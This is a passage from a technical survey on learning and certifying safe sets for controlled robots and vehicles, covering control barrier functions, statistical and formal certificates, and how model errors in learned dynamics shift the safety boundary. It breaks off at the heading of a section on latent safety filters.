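A rollout gives only a lower bound on V because a better controller might exist. If the network instead learns the value of one fixed policy, as in λ-Reachability, each rollout gives the exact value over its horizon. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) uses this easier target to build safety filters.

A *control barrier function* B is positive or zero inside a safe set and negative in the failure set. At every state in the safe set, some available control must keep B from falling faster than a chosen rate, which shrinks to zero at the boundary. A filter can then keep the system in the set by picking, from the controls that meet this condition, the one closest to the proposed control.

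Such functions are hard to write by hand when the controls have limits. For example, one might cap the car's speed at 1 m/s for every metre of distance to the wall. At 20 m this allows 20 m/s, but the car needs 50 m to stop from that speed.

So and colleagues prove that the value of any fixed policy is a valid barrier function. This value is the smallest margin still to come if the system follows the policy. It can't fall along the way, so the policy's own control always meets the barrier condition.

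The resulting set may be small. If the car's policy is to brake gently at 2 m/s², its value is d − v²/4, and the highest safe speed at 10 m is 6.3 m/s instead of 8.9 m/s. Because the filter can brake harder than the policy it learned from, So and colleagues treat the filter as the new policy, simulate it, learn its value and repeat. If the values are exact, the set can't shrink from one round to the next. For a point mass that must stay between two limits, the set almost filled the true safe set after two rounds.

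The network learns the value from segments of simulated rollouts. The training label for each segment is a minimum that includes the network's own value at the segment's last state. Training starts with a discount, which is gradually removed.

On a 16-variable model of an F-16 fighter jet, the filter had to prevent a crash while another controller commanded a dive into the ground. In the slice of the state space that So and colleagues plotted, it kept the aircraft safe across a much larger region than the competing filters did. In a simulation with two quadcopters and a moving obstacle, two rounds reduced the share of unsafe starting states almost to zero, 90% below the share for the next best method. The proof applies to the exact value of the policy, but the network only approximates that value. So and colleagues stress that they can't claim any safety guarantee without checking the barrier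 condition on the trained network.

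## Measuring the error and certifying a learned safe set

A learned V can have the wrong sign even when its training loss is low, and large systems usually have no grid solution to compare it with. Evidence that the sign is correct then has to come from simulations or from a proof about the trained network.

### What each error measure hides

The *mean squared error* includes errors that don't affect safety. If a network outputs 40 m for a slow car whose true V is 60 m, the squared error is 400 m², but a filter treats both values alike.

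The *volume error* weights a crash and an unnecessary stop equally, and it depends on how much empty road the test includes. Suppose a network mislabels 0.4% of the car's states at distances from 0 to 20 m and makes no mistakes farther away. Extending the range to 40 m halves the volume error, even though the network is the same.

The *false-safe rate* counts only unsafe states that are labelled safe, but papers divide that count by different totals. Suppose 500 of 10,000 test states are unsafe, and a network's only errors are labelling 50 of them safe. It has mislabelled 10% of the unsafe states, but only about 0.5% of the states it labels safe are unsafe. Chen and colleagues used the first rate for their humanoid robot. Statistical certificates use the second, which is much lower when unsafe states are rare.

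All three measures require the true V, or at least its sign. *Survival in rollouts* is the share of states labelled safe from which the learned safety policy avoids failure in simulation, so it can be computed without knowing V or its sign. Like the quadrotor's collision rates, it means little without the size of the set.

### Raising the threshold until nothing fails

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, turned survival in rollouts into a statistical certificate:

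1. Draw N random states whose learned V is above the current threshold. In the first round there is no threshold, so draw from the whole state space.
2. Simulate the learned safety policy from each state.
3. If any simulations fail, raise the threshold to the highest learned V among their starting states. Then go back to step 1 and draw new states.
4. If none fail, stop. The verified safe set contains every state whose learned V is above the threshold.

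For example, if three simulations fail from states with learned values of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.31, the new threshold is 0.31. The method doesn't need the true V, because an unsafe state fails under any policy. The share of failures is therefore at least as large as the share of unsafe states.

The final threshold also measures the quality of the network. Lin and Bansal tested this on a car, modeled with three state variables, that must avoid a disc with a radius of 0.25 m. When they deliberately stopped training after 8,000 of the usual 100,000 rounds, the threshold was 0.37, more than the disc's radius. With full training it was −0.0016. A negative threshold means that the verified set was larger than the learned one, so the network had slightly underestimated the safe set.

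In a problem with three cars and nine variables, verification removed 26% of the learned safe set. The certificates allowed a failure rate of 0.1%, but the measured rates were between 0.0003% and 0.0032% over a million fresh rollouts per problem. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later training methods have produced larger verified sets than the early DeepReach networks used here.

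A single threshold excludes more states than necessary when the errors cluster. The undertrained network's failures were concentrated around one heading of the car, but the threshold rose for every heading. Lin and Bansal therefore trained a second network to predict how badly a rollout from each starting state would go, divided the states into ten groups by that prediction and gave each group its own threshold. The verified set grew by 35%.

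### How many rollouts are enough?

Suppose that a share p of the states above the threshold fail, and that p is larger than the tolerated share ε. Each random state survives with probability 1 − p, so N independent states all survive with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep the chance of approving such a set below β, choose N so that (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln β. Dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

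N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is about 36,800. The 2022 paper used a looser formula that required 75,683. The exact formula gives:

| Tolerated share ε | Rollouts for β = 0.05 | Rollouts for β = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 3,666 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 36,823 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 3,684,118 |

The required number of rollouts grows slowly as the confidence level rises. Reducing β from one in twenty to one in ten quadrillion takes only about 12 times as many rollouts, while reducing ε by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, so the method still works when there are too many of them for a grid.

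Each round of the procedure has a chance of at most β of approving a bad set, so four rounds have a chance of at most 4β. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, the increase makes no practical difference.

### Accepting a few failures

Requiring zero failures means that a single bad state with a high learned V can remove a large part of the safe set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allowed k failures among N rollouts. The certificate holds if a true failure rate of ε would produce k or fewer failures with probability at most β:

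Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i rollouts from N. With k = 0, only (1 − ε)ᴺ remains, as before. For 731 failures in 3,684,118 rollouts, the observed rate is 0.020% and the certified rate with β = 10⁻¹⁶ is about 0.027%.

For the three cars, lowering the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the verified set from 56% to 81% of the state space. The larger set may contain 26 times the share of unsafe states, so whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how severe a crash would be.

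Sometimes the policy is good but the learned V ranks the states badly. In a rocket-landing problem with no-go zones, no threshold on V achieved 99.99% safety. Lin and Bansal then retrained the value network on the results of the original policy's rollouts, giving errors on the cautious side only a thousandth of the usual weight. With the new values, they could verify 19% of the state space without changing the policy.

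### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* sets a threshold from held-out examples. Suppose an engineer simulates the policy from 99 random states and records how far the learned V exceeded the margin achieved from each one. If a new state comes from the same source, its overestimate is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a one in 100 chance of being the largest. Subtracting the largest of the 99 recorded overestimates from the learned V therefore gives a lower bound on the margin that holds for the new rollout with 99% probability.

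For an allowed error rate of α and N held-out examples, the correction is the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the examples' errors are sorted from smallest to largest. The network doesn't need to be accurate, because larger errors produce a larger correction.

It does require *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. Successive states of one flight usually aren't, because each depends on the one before. Held-out examples from an empty warehouse aren't exchangeable with new ones from a crowded warehouse either.

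If k of N rollouts from a safe set fail, the conformal guarantee is that a new random state from the set survives with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1). After 36,823 rollouts without a failure, the chance of failure is therefore at most 0.0027%. This is much lower than the 0.1% in the table because it is an average over all the samples that the engineer might have drawn. An unlucky sample could have missed a larger unsafe region.

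Lin and Bansal use a Beta distribution to describe the uncertain true survival rate behind any one sample. Requiring a bound that holds for all but a fraction β of samples gives the same binomial condition as above. They also prove more generally that this kind of conformal calibration reduces to their scenario method.

Both guarantees still average over states. A verified set might consist of 1,000 regions of equal volume, of which 999 are safe and one is always unsafe. A certificate of 99.9% safety would be correct, but a robot whose charging station is in the unsafe region would fail every time it started there.

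### How 0.1% of the volume can cause 10% of flights to fail

A safety filter makes this problem worse. If the task controller keeps pushing the system towards an obstacle, the filter can hold it near the boundary of the verified set much of the time. The remaining unsafe states are likely to be near the boundary too, because raising the threshold removes the unsafe states below it and tends to leave those just above it.

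Suppose 0.1% of the verified volume is unsafe, and all the unsafe states lie in a band that makes up 1% of the volume, next to the boundary. Then 10% of the states in the band are unsafe. If every flight enters the band once, at a random point, 10% of flights will fail, and if every flight enters it at ten independent random points, about 65% will fail. The certificate is still correct, because it applies to states drawn at random from the whole verified set.

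This is close to a worst case, since the unsafe share is probably far below 0.1% after 36,823 rollouts without a failure. At 0.0032%, the highest rate Lin and Bansal measured in their 2022 tests, one entry per flight would cause about 0.3% of flights to fail. A set certified despite observed failures is more likely to have an unsafe share near the certified limit.

In high dimensions, a small fraction of the volume can also cover a wide range of every state variable. In ten dimensions, a cube half as wide as the state space along every axis contains only 1/1,024 of the volume, or slightly less than 0.1%. If the verified set nearly fills the state space, a 99.9% certificate can be correct even if every state in this cube is unsafe. A drone that usually flies level at moderate speed might spend most of its time in this cube.

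An engineer can reduce the problem by running the task controller and the filter together in simulation, recording the states where the filter intervenes, and starting the test rollouts from those states. The resulting certificate covers the states that matter, but only for that task controller, because another controller might approach the boundary of the safe set somewhere else.

No choice of starting states can correct a wrong simulator. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 4 m/s² but the real one brakes at only 3.5 m/s². From 8.9 m/s, the simulated car always stops in 9.9 m, while the real car needs 11.3 m and hits a wall 10 m away. Running more rollouts would only make the engineer more confident about the simulated car. The false-safe rate for Chen and colleagues' humanoid was far higher on the real robot than in simulation. Lin and Bansal's certificates also leave out worst-case disturbances,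 which both papers list as future work.

### Turning the residual into a proof

A certificate for every state has to replace random samples with a mathematical bound. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, start from the residual. Suppose the learned V differs from the margin by at most ε₁ at the end of the time horizon and violates the reachability equation by at most ε₂ everywhere. Each second can then add at most ε₂ to the error, so the total error at time t is at most

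ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

Every state whose learned V is above this number is safe over the horizon.

Solanki and colleagues prove the two bounds with an *SMT solver*, a program that either finds a possible counterexample to a formula or proves that none exists. If the solver finds a state with a larger violation, they train the network further near that state and run the solver again.

The example has two state variables, position and velocity, and a network with one hidden layer of 16 units. The solver certified a total error of 0.30 in 23 minutes and, after more training, 0.243 in 92 minutes. The attempt to reach the next target, 0.219, failed. An error of 0.243 is large for this problem, whose margin function never goes below −0.5. Larger networks make the solver's formulas harder to check, and a smooth network may be unable to reach a small residual where the true V has a kink.

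### Following every possible path

Other methods bound all the paths that can start near a given state. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, use a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how much one time step can increase the distance between two states. Their certificate works as follows:

1. Simulate the learned policy from one state without disturbances, and record its controls.
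2. Consider every state within a small distance of the start, and calculate how far its path under the same controls could stray from the simulated one, including the effect of the worst disturbances.
3. At each time step, subtract from the simulated margin the largest reduction that this distance could cause.
4. If the margins stay positive until every path has reached the target, certify the whole neighbourhood of the starting state.

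The possible distance can grow exponentially with time. If each step can increase it by 10%, an initial distance of 1 cm becomes 4 cm after 15 steps, 17 cm after 30 and 138 m after 100. Li and colleagues used horizons of 15 and 30 steps. They also developed a tighter version that uses optimisation to search for the worst state in a smaller region around the simulated path.

Both versions were tested on a drone race with 12 state variables, in which one drone must overtake another whose acceleration is partly unpredictable. In simulations with random disturbances, the learned policy succeeded from 89% of the states in the learned set and from all the tested states in the set certified by the tighter version. In a ten-variable highway problem, the corresponding rates were 99.2% and 100%.

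The computation needed for one check grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but covering a large region can take exponentially many checks. With ten neighbourhoods along each axis, a 12-variable region would need a trillion checks. Li and colleagues can avoid this by checking only the neighbourhood of the current state, ten times a second while the system runs.

### Bounding a neural simulator

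*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses a neural network verifier to verify a controller when the dynamics are a ReLU network. Such a verifier takes a box of possible inputs and returns two linear functions that bound the network's output from below and above throughout the box (*GUARDIAN*, 2026). These functions give a box that contains every possible next state, and the verifier repeats the calculation from there. If none of the boxes up to step K overlaps the failure set, every state in the starting box is safe for K steps.

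The boxes tend to become too large. For example, if a system rotates a square of states by 45 degrees at each step without stretching it, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If the verifier starts each step from the previous box, the width grows 32-fold in ten steps, although the true set hasn't grown. Verifying several steps together can avoid some of this growth, but it takes more memory, and the bounds still become looser over long horizons.

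Wu and colleagues therefore train the controller to be easy to verify. They start with a one-step horizon, extend it gradually, and keep returning to states that came close to failure at earlier steps. If one controller doesn't work for every starting state, they train others for the remaining regions. On five simulated driving and drone tasks, they verified horizons up to about ten times longer than earlier methods could.

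### Certifying only a small base set

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) prove safety only for a small *base set* around a steady state, such as level flight, without certifying the learned policy. A simple linear controller can keep the system in this base set indefinitely. From other states, a learned backup policy steers the system toward the base set. A state belongs to the larger safe set if a simulation of the backup policy from that state reaches the base set in time without failing.

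At each control step, the filter simulates the backup policy and calculates how the proposed action would change the simulated path. It then makes the smallest change to the action that keeps a safe return possible. A poor backup policy shrinks the safe set but can't make the certificate wrong, because the filter relies only on returns it has simulated.

The largest test was a quadrotor with ten state variables, which had to stay below 3 m while following a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 m. Yun and colleagues trained ten controllers and tested each in 1,000 episodes, and the quadrotor stayed below the limit in all of them. Ten thousand successes alone would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, so the stronger guarantee comes from the proof. When they removed the filter after training, no episode was safe.

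The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. In a separate three-variable test, the safe set covered 98.18% of a grid solution on one cross-section, so this certificate need not be very conservative.

The certificates differ mainly in what they assume:

| Certificate | Largest test described here | What it covers | Main assumptions |
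|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Bansal | 9 variables | All but a share ε of states, over a fixed horizon | Correct simulator, random starts, no worst-case disturbance |
| Solanki and colleagues | 2 variables | Every state, over a fixed horizon | Known equations, very small network |
| Li and colleagues | 12 variables | Every state near a checked one, until it reaches the target | Known Lipschitz constants, bounded disturbances |
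| Wu and colleagues | Five driving and drone tasks | Every state in a starting box, for K steps | Dynamics exactly equal to a known ReLU network |
| Yun and colleagues | 10 variables | Every start from which the backup policy works, without a time limit | Known deterministic dynamics, sufficiently frequent control |

The proofs therefore depend on the model as much as the statistical certificates do. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), methods that propagate sets of states are fundamentally limited by their need for highly accurate, deterministic models. Yun and colleagues haven't yet extended their method to uncertain dynamics or tested it on hardware.

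Li and colleagues flew real drones from 50 certified starting states. A few crashed because a battery was low or natural light disturbed the motion-tracking system, and the researchers excluded those flights as outliers. With charged batteries and working sensors, the drone overtook its rival from all 50 states. The certificate did not cover a low battery because the 12 state variables were all positions and velocities.

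## How errors in learned dynamics move the boundary

Suppose an engineer fits a model of a car to data from dry roads, and in this model the brakes slow the car at 4 m/s². On a wet road, they slow the real car at only 3 m/s². From 8 m/s, the stopping distance is 8 m in the model but 10.7 m on the wet road. If the car starts braking between 8 m and 10.7 m from a wall, the computed V is positive, but the car hits the wall.

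The falsely safe strip is v²/24 metres wide, so it grows from 2.7 m at 8 m/s to 10.7 m at 16 m/s. If the model used 3 m/s² and the true value were 4 m/s², the same strip would be falsely unsafe.

A model like this, fitted to recorded data to predict the next state from the current state and action, is called *learned dynamics*. Its errors can look harmless in a one-step test. Over a tenth of a second, this model's predictions are off by 0.1 m/s in speed and half a centimetre in position.

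The error can be detected while the car is driving. Full braking never lowers a correct V, but the model's value, d − v²/8, falls by v/4 metres per second when the car brakes at only 3 m/s². By the time the car has stopped, the value has fallen by 2.7 m, the width of the strip. A filter could check for such a fall, but a car that starts inside the strip can't avoid the wall even if the filter detects the fall immediately.

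### How a one-step error grows

Suppose the model's prediction is never off by more than ε after one step. Start the real system and the model in the same state, apply the same controls to both, and let eₖ be the distance between their states after k steps. At the next step, the dynamics can multiply the existing distance by up to L, the Lipschitz constant, and the model adds a new error of up to ε:

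eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε.

Since e₀ is zero, the bound is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps it is

ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply Hε if L = 1. For ε = 0.01:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

If L is below 1, nearby states move closer together and the error levels off. This can happen when a low-level controller already stabilises the robot. If L is above 1, a better model helps less than proportionally. With L = 1.1, cutting the one-step error to a tenth only roughly doubles the number of steps before the bound reaches about 1, from 25 to 48.

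Model error also matters for proofs about learned dynamics. Wu and colleagues give the example of a drone that needs a verified 50-step path through obstacles, and their proofs treat the neural network that models the drone as exact. If the network were off by 1 cm per step and the Lipschitz constant L were 1.1, the real drone could end up 11.6 m from the verified path.

The same bound applies to V if there is no disturbance and the margin l is a distance, so that it changes by no more than the state does. For any one control sequence, the smallest margins along the real and predicted paths over H steps then differ by at most ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1). The same limit holds for the best sequence, and therefore for the error in V.

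Raising the filter's threshold by this amount would remove every false safe error over that horizon. For the braking car, with 0.1-second steps and equal weight on metres and metres per second, ε is about 0.1 and L is about 1.05. The bound after two seconds is 3.4 m, and the two cars' positions differ by 2 m, so the bound is reasonable here.

The required threshold soon becomes too large to be useful as the horizon grows. A drone in a corridor 10 m wide is never more than 5 m from a wall, so its V can't exceed 5 m. With an error of 1 cm per step and L = 1.1, the threshold passes 5 m at 42 steps, or about four seconds at ten steps per second, and no state then qualifies as safe.

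### The best action may be the worst-modelled one

The bound assumes that the one-step error is small for every action, but a model is usually accurate only for actions in its training data. Suppose the drivers who recorded the data never pressed the brake pedal past 60%, where the car decelerates at 3.6 m/s². A model that extrapolates linearly predicts 6 m/s² for a fully pressed pedal, but the wheels actually lock and the car decelerates at only 3 m/s².

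The model appears perfect when tested on more data from the same drivers. But the maximum over actions selects a fully pressed pedal at every step, because the model predicts the strongest braking there. From 8 m/s, the model predicts a stopping distance of 5.3 m. The car actually needs 8.9 m with the pedal at 60% and 10.7 m with it fully pressed. The learned safe set therefore wrongly includes gaps between 5.3 m and 8.9 m. At gaps between 8.9 m and 10.7 m, the car could stop with the pedal at 60%, but it crashes because the learned safety policy presses the pedal fully.

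A fixed error in the model doesn't average out with further training, as the noise in a critic does. A rollout in a learned model therefore no longer guarantees a lower bound on V, and searching through more control sequences can push the label too high by finding more of the model's mistakes. Minimizing over disturbances has the opposite effect, because it selects transitions that the model wrongly predicts to be dangerous.

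In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) trained five networks on 300 samples from a simulated pendulum and computed a safe set from the networks' uncorrected average prediction. The set included unsafe states. They repeated the test with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which carried a payload and had to stay inside a rectangle. From two starting states that the average model labelled safe, its safety policy drove the robot out of the rectangle both times. These tests don't separate the effect of the maximum from that of ordinary model error.

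### Treating model error as a disturbance

The usual remedy is to estimate how wrong the model could be in each state and treat the error as a worst-case disturbance within that range. If the car's braking could be anything from 3 to 4 m/s², the worst case is 3, and using it removes the strip of states wrongly marked safe. But a car that can brake at 4 m/s² then has to start braking 2.7 m earlier than necessary.

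Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, developed this approach from a 2014 conference paper. They start with a simple known model and estimate its error with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that returns an estimate and a standard deviation at every state. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows farther away. The method works as follows:

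1. Subtract the simple model's prediction from each measured acceleration to get the model error at that state.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to these errors.
3. At every grid point, let the disturbance take any value in the 95% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus about two standard deviations.
4. Solve the reachability problem on the grid with this disturbance.

The method assumes that the error changes smoothly with the state, that the Gaussian process describes it well, and that it doesn't depend on the action. The method would therefore miss the locked wheels in the example above. Fisac and colleagues say the theory can be adapted to drop the assumption about the action.

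The 95% also applies to each state separately. If the errors at 25 states were independent, the chance that all 25 lay inside their intervals would be 28%. Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, so the real chance is higher, but still below 95%.

Fisac and colleagues prove that it is enough for the interval to be right at every state where V equals some number α between zero and the present V. The safety policy can then keep V from falling below α by acting whenever the system reaches one of those states. Checking all of them was too slow to do in flight, so their filter checks only the present state. If recent measurements cast doubt on the interval there, the safety policy takes over.

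One test of this method used a quadrotor that moved up and down between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m, a problem with two state variables. In one flight, a learning controller started with all its parameters at zero and let the quadrotor fall. The safety policy stopped the fall above the floor, and within about a minute the controller was roughly following its target height.

In another flight, the drone began with a cautious error bound of ±1.5 m/s² everywhere. After ten seconds, the Gaussian process produced a larger safe set, which turned out to be too large because its 95% interval was overconfident with so little data. The check on recent measurements kept the drone away from the ground until a set based on 20 seconds of data replaced the oversized one, and this may have prevented a crash.

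In a third test, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. The drone repeatedly hit the ground without the check, but avoided the windy region when the check was on. Each new safe set took about two seconds to compute. The grid limits the method to a few variables.

Wang and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with the disagreement among their five networks. Each network predicts two parts of the motion, one independent of the control and one proportional to it. The disturbance can change each part by up to three standard deviations of the five predictions. The allowed error therefore grows with the size of the control, which suits errors like those of the brake when it is pressed hard.

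For the pendulum, the resulting safe set lay entirely inside the true one. A constant error bound from conformal calibration left no safe set, because it assumed the same large error even in states where the model was accurate. The guarantee holds only if the true error stays within the networks' disagreement. Five networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and Wang and colleagues concede that their bounds may not reflect the real errors. They also say the method does not scale well to more variables.

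### Bounding the Hamiltonian from recorded data

The reachability equation uses the dynamics only through the Hamiltonian, the rate at which V changes under the best action. An engineer can therefore bound the Hamiltonian from data without fitting a model. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Lipschitz constant that limits how quickly the state's velocity can change from one state to another under the same control.

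For example, suppose a recorded car braked at 3 m/s² while travelling at 8 m/s, and the braking can change by at most 0.1 m/s² for every metre per second of speed. At 12 m/s, the same pedal position must then achieve at least 2.6 m/s². In general, if data point i has state xᵢ and velocity vᵢ, the Hamiltonian at a state x is at least

max over i of { ∇V·vᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖‖∇V‖ },

where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the velocity. Each data point gets the least favourable velocity that is still possible, and the best data point counts. The maximum can't exploit an untested action, because it ranges only over actions that someone has recorded. The computed V is never above the true V, so every state in the computed safe set is safe.

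The proof requires a valid Lipschitz constant and exact measurements. The guarantee fails if the constant is too small, and the safe set shrinks if it is too large. Evaluating the bound at one state takes time proportional to the number of data points times the number of variables, but a grid solver must evaluate it in every cell.

*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with a Gaussian process for the whole dynamics. The uncertainty depends on both state and action, and the method needs no simple model to start from. It makes the uncertainty band wide enough to cover the true dynamics everywhere at once with a stated probability. In one test, this took 4.7 standard deviations for 90% probability and 5.6 for 99.9%, compared with about two for a 95% interval at a single state.

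In that test, with 100 data points, Oh and colleagues' safe set covered 74.6% of the true one at 90% probability and 68.3% at 99.9%. The Lipschitz method covered 51.3%, even though they gave it a constant computed from the true dynamics. These guarantees hold only at the solver's grid points. A more cautious version that also holds for all the states in between covered 48.7% at 99.9% probability, slightly less than the Lipschitz method.

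The gap was much larger for a system of random polynomials with 50 data points, where the new method recovered 92.4% and the Lipschitz method 11.4%. But the new method's share fell to 57.0% when Oh and colleagues assumed rougher dynamics, so the result depends heavily on an assumption that can't be fully checked against the data. They also calibrated the uncertainty on only 10,000 of the grid's 100 million state-action combinations, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this test. The computed sets did still lie inside the true one.

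All of these systems had two state variables and noise-free data. A 2026 extension of the Lipschitz method allows for noise and disturbances, according to Oh and colleagues, but still needs a known bound on how fast the dynamics can change.

### Growing the safe set as data arrive

A cautious safe set prevents the robot from collecting data outside it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) starts with a small region in which a known controller is safe and gradually expands that region.

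The safety test uses a *Lyapunov function*, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. It is zero at a goal state and positive everywhere else. If the controller lowers it at every step from all states below a certain height, a system that starts below that height stays below it and eventually reaches the goal. With a learned model, the height after the next step is uncertain, so the test checks that the highest plausible value is below the current height. For example, a state at height 1.00 with a predicted next height of 0.90 ± 0.05 passes, because 0.95 is below 1.00. The test covers only grid points, so it also subtracts a correction from the current height to account for the states between them. A correction of 0.08 would lower the limit to 0.92, and the state would fail.

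The algorithm then considers only the state-action pairs whose outcome is certain to stay in the region, and picks the one for which the model's prediction is most uncertain. It takes a measurement there, updates the model and controller, and tests whether the region can grow. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system never leaves the true safe region while it learns.

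The proof needs a Lyapunov function, a safe initial controller, Lipschitz constants and a model whose error bars are reliable everywhere at once. Wu and colleagues object that these assumptions are too idealised to hold in practice. The region is also generally smaller than the largest safe set, because every state in it must return to the goal and its shape must match the Lyapunov function.

Berkenkamp and colleagues ran a test on a simulated pendulum, starting with a model that had the wrong mass and no friction. The safe region grew considerably after 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell. To learn faster, they used narrower error bars in this test, which are reliable for each state separately rather than for all states at once. The grid again limits the number of variables the method can handle.

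Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, avoid the grid by assuming that the equations are known except for a few numbers, such as the mass of an object that a robot arm is holding. They first train a safety policy by reinforcement learning, with these numbers as an extra input. While the robot is running, the filter repeats three steps:

1. Simulate the safety policy from the present state for many plausible values of the unknown numbers, and take the worst margin.
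2. Let the task controller act if this margin is above a threshold. Otherwise, apply the safety policy.
3. Use the observed next state to narrow the range of plausible values.

If the car's braking deceleration could be anywhere from 3 to 4 m/s², the worst-case margin with 10 m left to stop from 8 m/s is −0.7 m, so the filter brakes. Once the data narrow that range to 3.4–3.6 m/s², the worst-case margin is +0.6 m, and the car may continue.

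Starting every rollout from a measured state also prevents errors from building up over the whole drive. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, a ten-step rollout is off by at most 0.16 however long the robot has been running, while a single 100-step prediction could be off by 1,378. Training can limit errors the same way, by starting short rollouts from recorded states, but the labels then cover only a short horizon unless they include the network's own V at the last state.

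The filter is provably cautious over the length of the rollout if the true value is among those simulated. A continuous range has infinitely many values, so in practice Shih and colleagues simulate a fine selection and lose the guarantee. They ran 200 simulated trials per system and compared their filter with one that kept using the initial estimate. The table gives the share of trials without a collision, for difficult starts and the larger of two levels of uncertainty:

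| System | State variables | Initial estimate | Updated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | 4 | 85% | 99.5% |
| Three-link arm | 6 | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Three-link arm with damped joints | 6 | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 85% | 95% |

The calculation took between 0.10 and 0.25 seconds per time step, which is slow for a fast robot. From random starts, the two filters performed about equally well. The undamped three-link arm still collided in most of its difficult trials, probably because its safety policy was poor. Shih and colleagues say that damping makes a good policy easier to learn. Even an accurate estimate of the mass can't prevent collisions if the policy can't avoid the obstacle.

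### Learning the Hamiltonian of a black-box simulator

For systems with an accurate simulator whose equations are unavailable or too awkward to use, Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, train a network to predict only the Hamiltonian. For each training example, they draw a random state and a random direction for the slope of V, then simulate one very short step with each of up to 10,000 random controls. The label is the fastest rise of V along that direction. They train a second network to predict which control achieved it.

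Doubling the slope of V doubles the Hamiltonian, so the network only needs to learn the Hamiltonian for slopes of length 1. A grid solver or DeepReach can then use the network in place of the equations of motion. If the network's error is at most η, the error in V grows by at most η times the length of the slope every second. In an unstable system, the slope can grow exponentially with the horizon, as in the table for L = 1.1, so this bound can too.

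If the best setting of each control is always one of its extremes, the simulator can try them all, so no Hamiltonian network is needed. For a five-variable bicycle robot, the version without the network almost exactly matched the grid solution from the true equations. The version with the learned Hamiltonian had a mean squared error of 4.45 × 10⁻⁴.

There was no grid solution for the larger tests, so Chilakamarri and colleagues compared the share of the state space that each method could not verify as safe, with at most 0.1% of the verified states allowed to fail. Smaller is better:

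| Method | Car with slipping tyres | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 8 |
| Learned Hamiltonian | 4.3% | 8.4% |
| Extreme controls only | 10.3% | 34.0% |
| Discounted value learning | 8.5% | 30.8% |
| Five learned models, disagreement as disturbance | 5.6% | 17.5% |

(Two of the robot's eight variables are a network's summary of its joints, foot contacts and other details.)

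Using only extreme controls is too cautious for the car because full braking and full steering together make it slide. The last row of the table shows the method of Wang and colleagues, with DeepReach instead of a grid. For the four-legged robot, this method left about twice as much of the state space unverified as the learned Hamiltonian did. In a simulated obstacle course, the robot took a detour with the disturbance-based filter and went through a gap with the filter that used the learned Hamiltonian.

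The comparison favours the learned Hamiltonian because it was trained with free access to a simulator. The car's million training examples, with 10,000 controls each, required ten billion simulated steps, and nobody could return a real car to exactly the same state 10,000 times. The method also inherits every error in the simulator. The Hamiltonian network takes both the state and the slope of V, so it has twice as many inputs as there are state variables. Chilakamarri and colleagues expect this to be a serious obstacle in very high dimensions.

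## Computing safety values inside a world model

Chilakamarri and colleagues did not need the equations of motion because they had a simulator. An engineer who wants to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of sweets usually has neither the equations nor a simulator. The bag folds differently every time, the sweets slide over one another, and the cameras can't see them inside the bag. Even if the engineer knew the position of every sweet, they would find it very hard to write down how the gripper, bag and table interact, or a formula for the distance to a spill. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table.

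Latent Safety Filters, by Nakamura and colleagues, needs only camera recordings and labelled images. It learns the dynamics from the recordings and the failure set from the labelled images, then uses both to solve the usual recursion for the safety value.

### From images to a latent state

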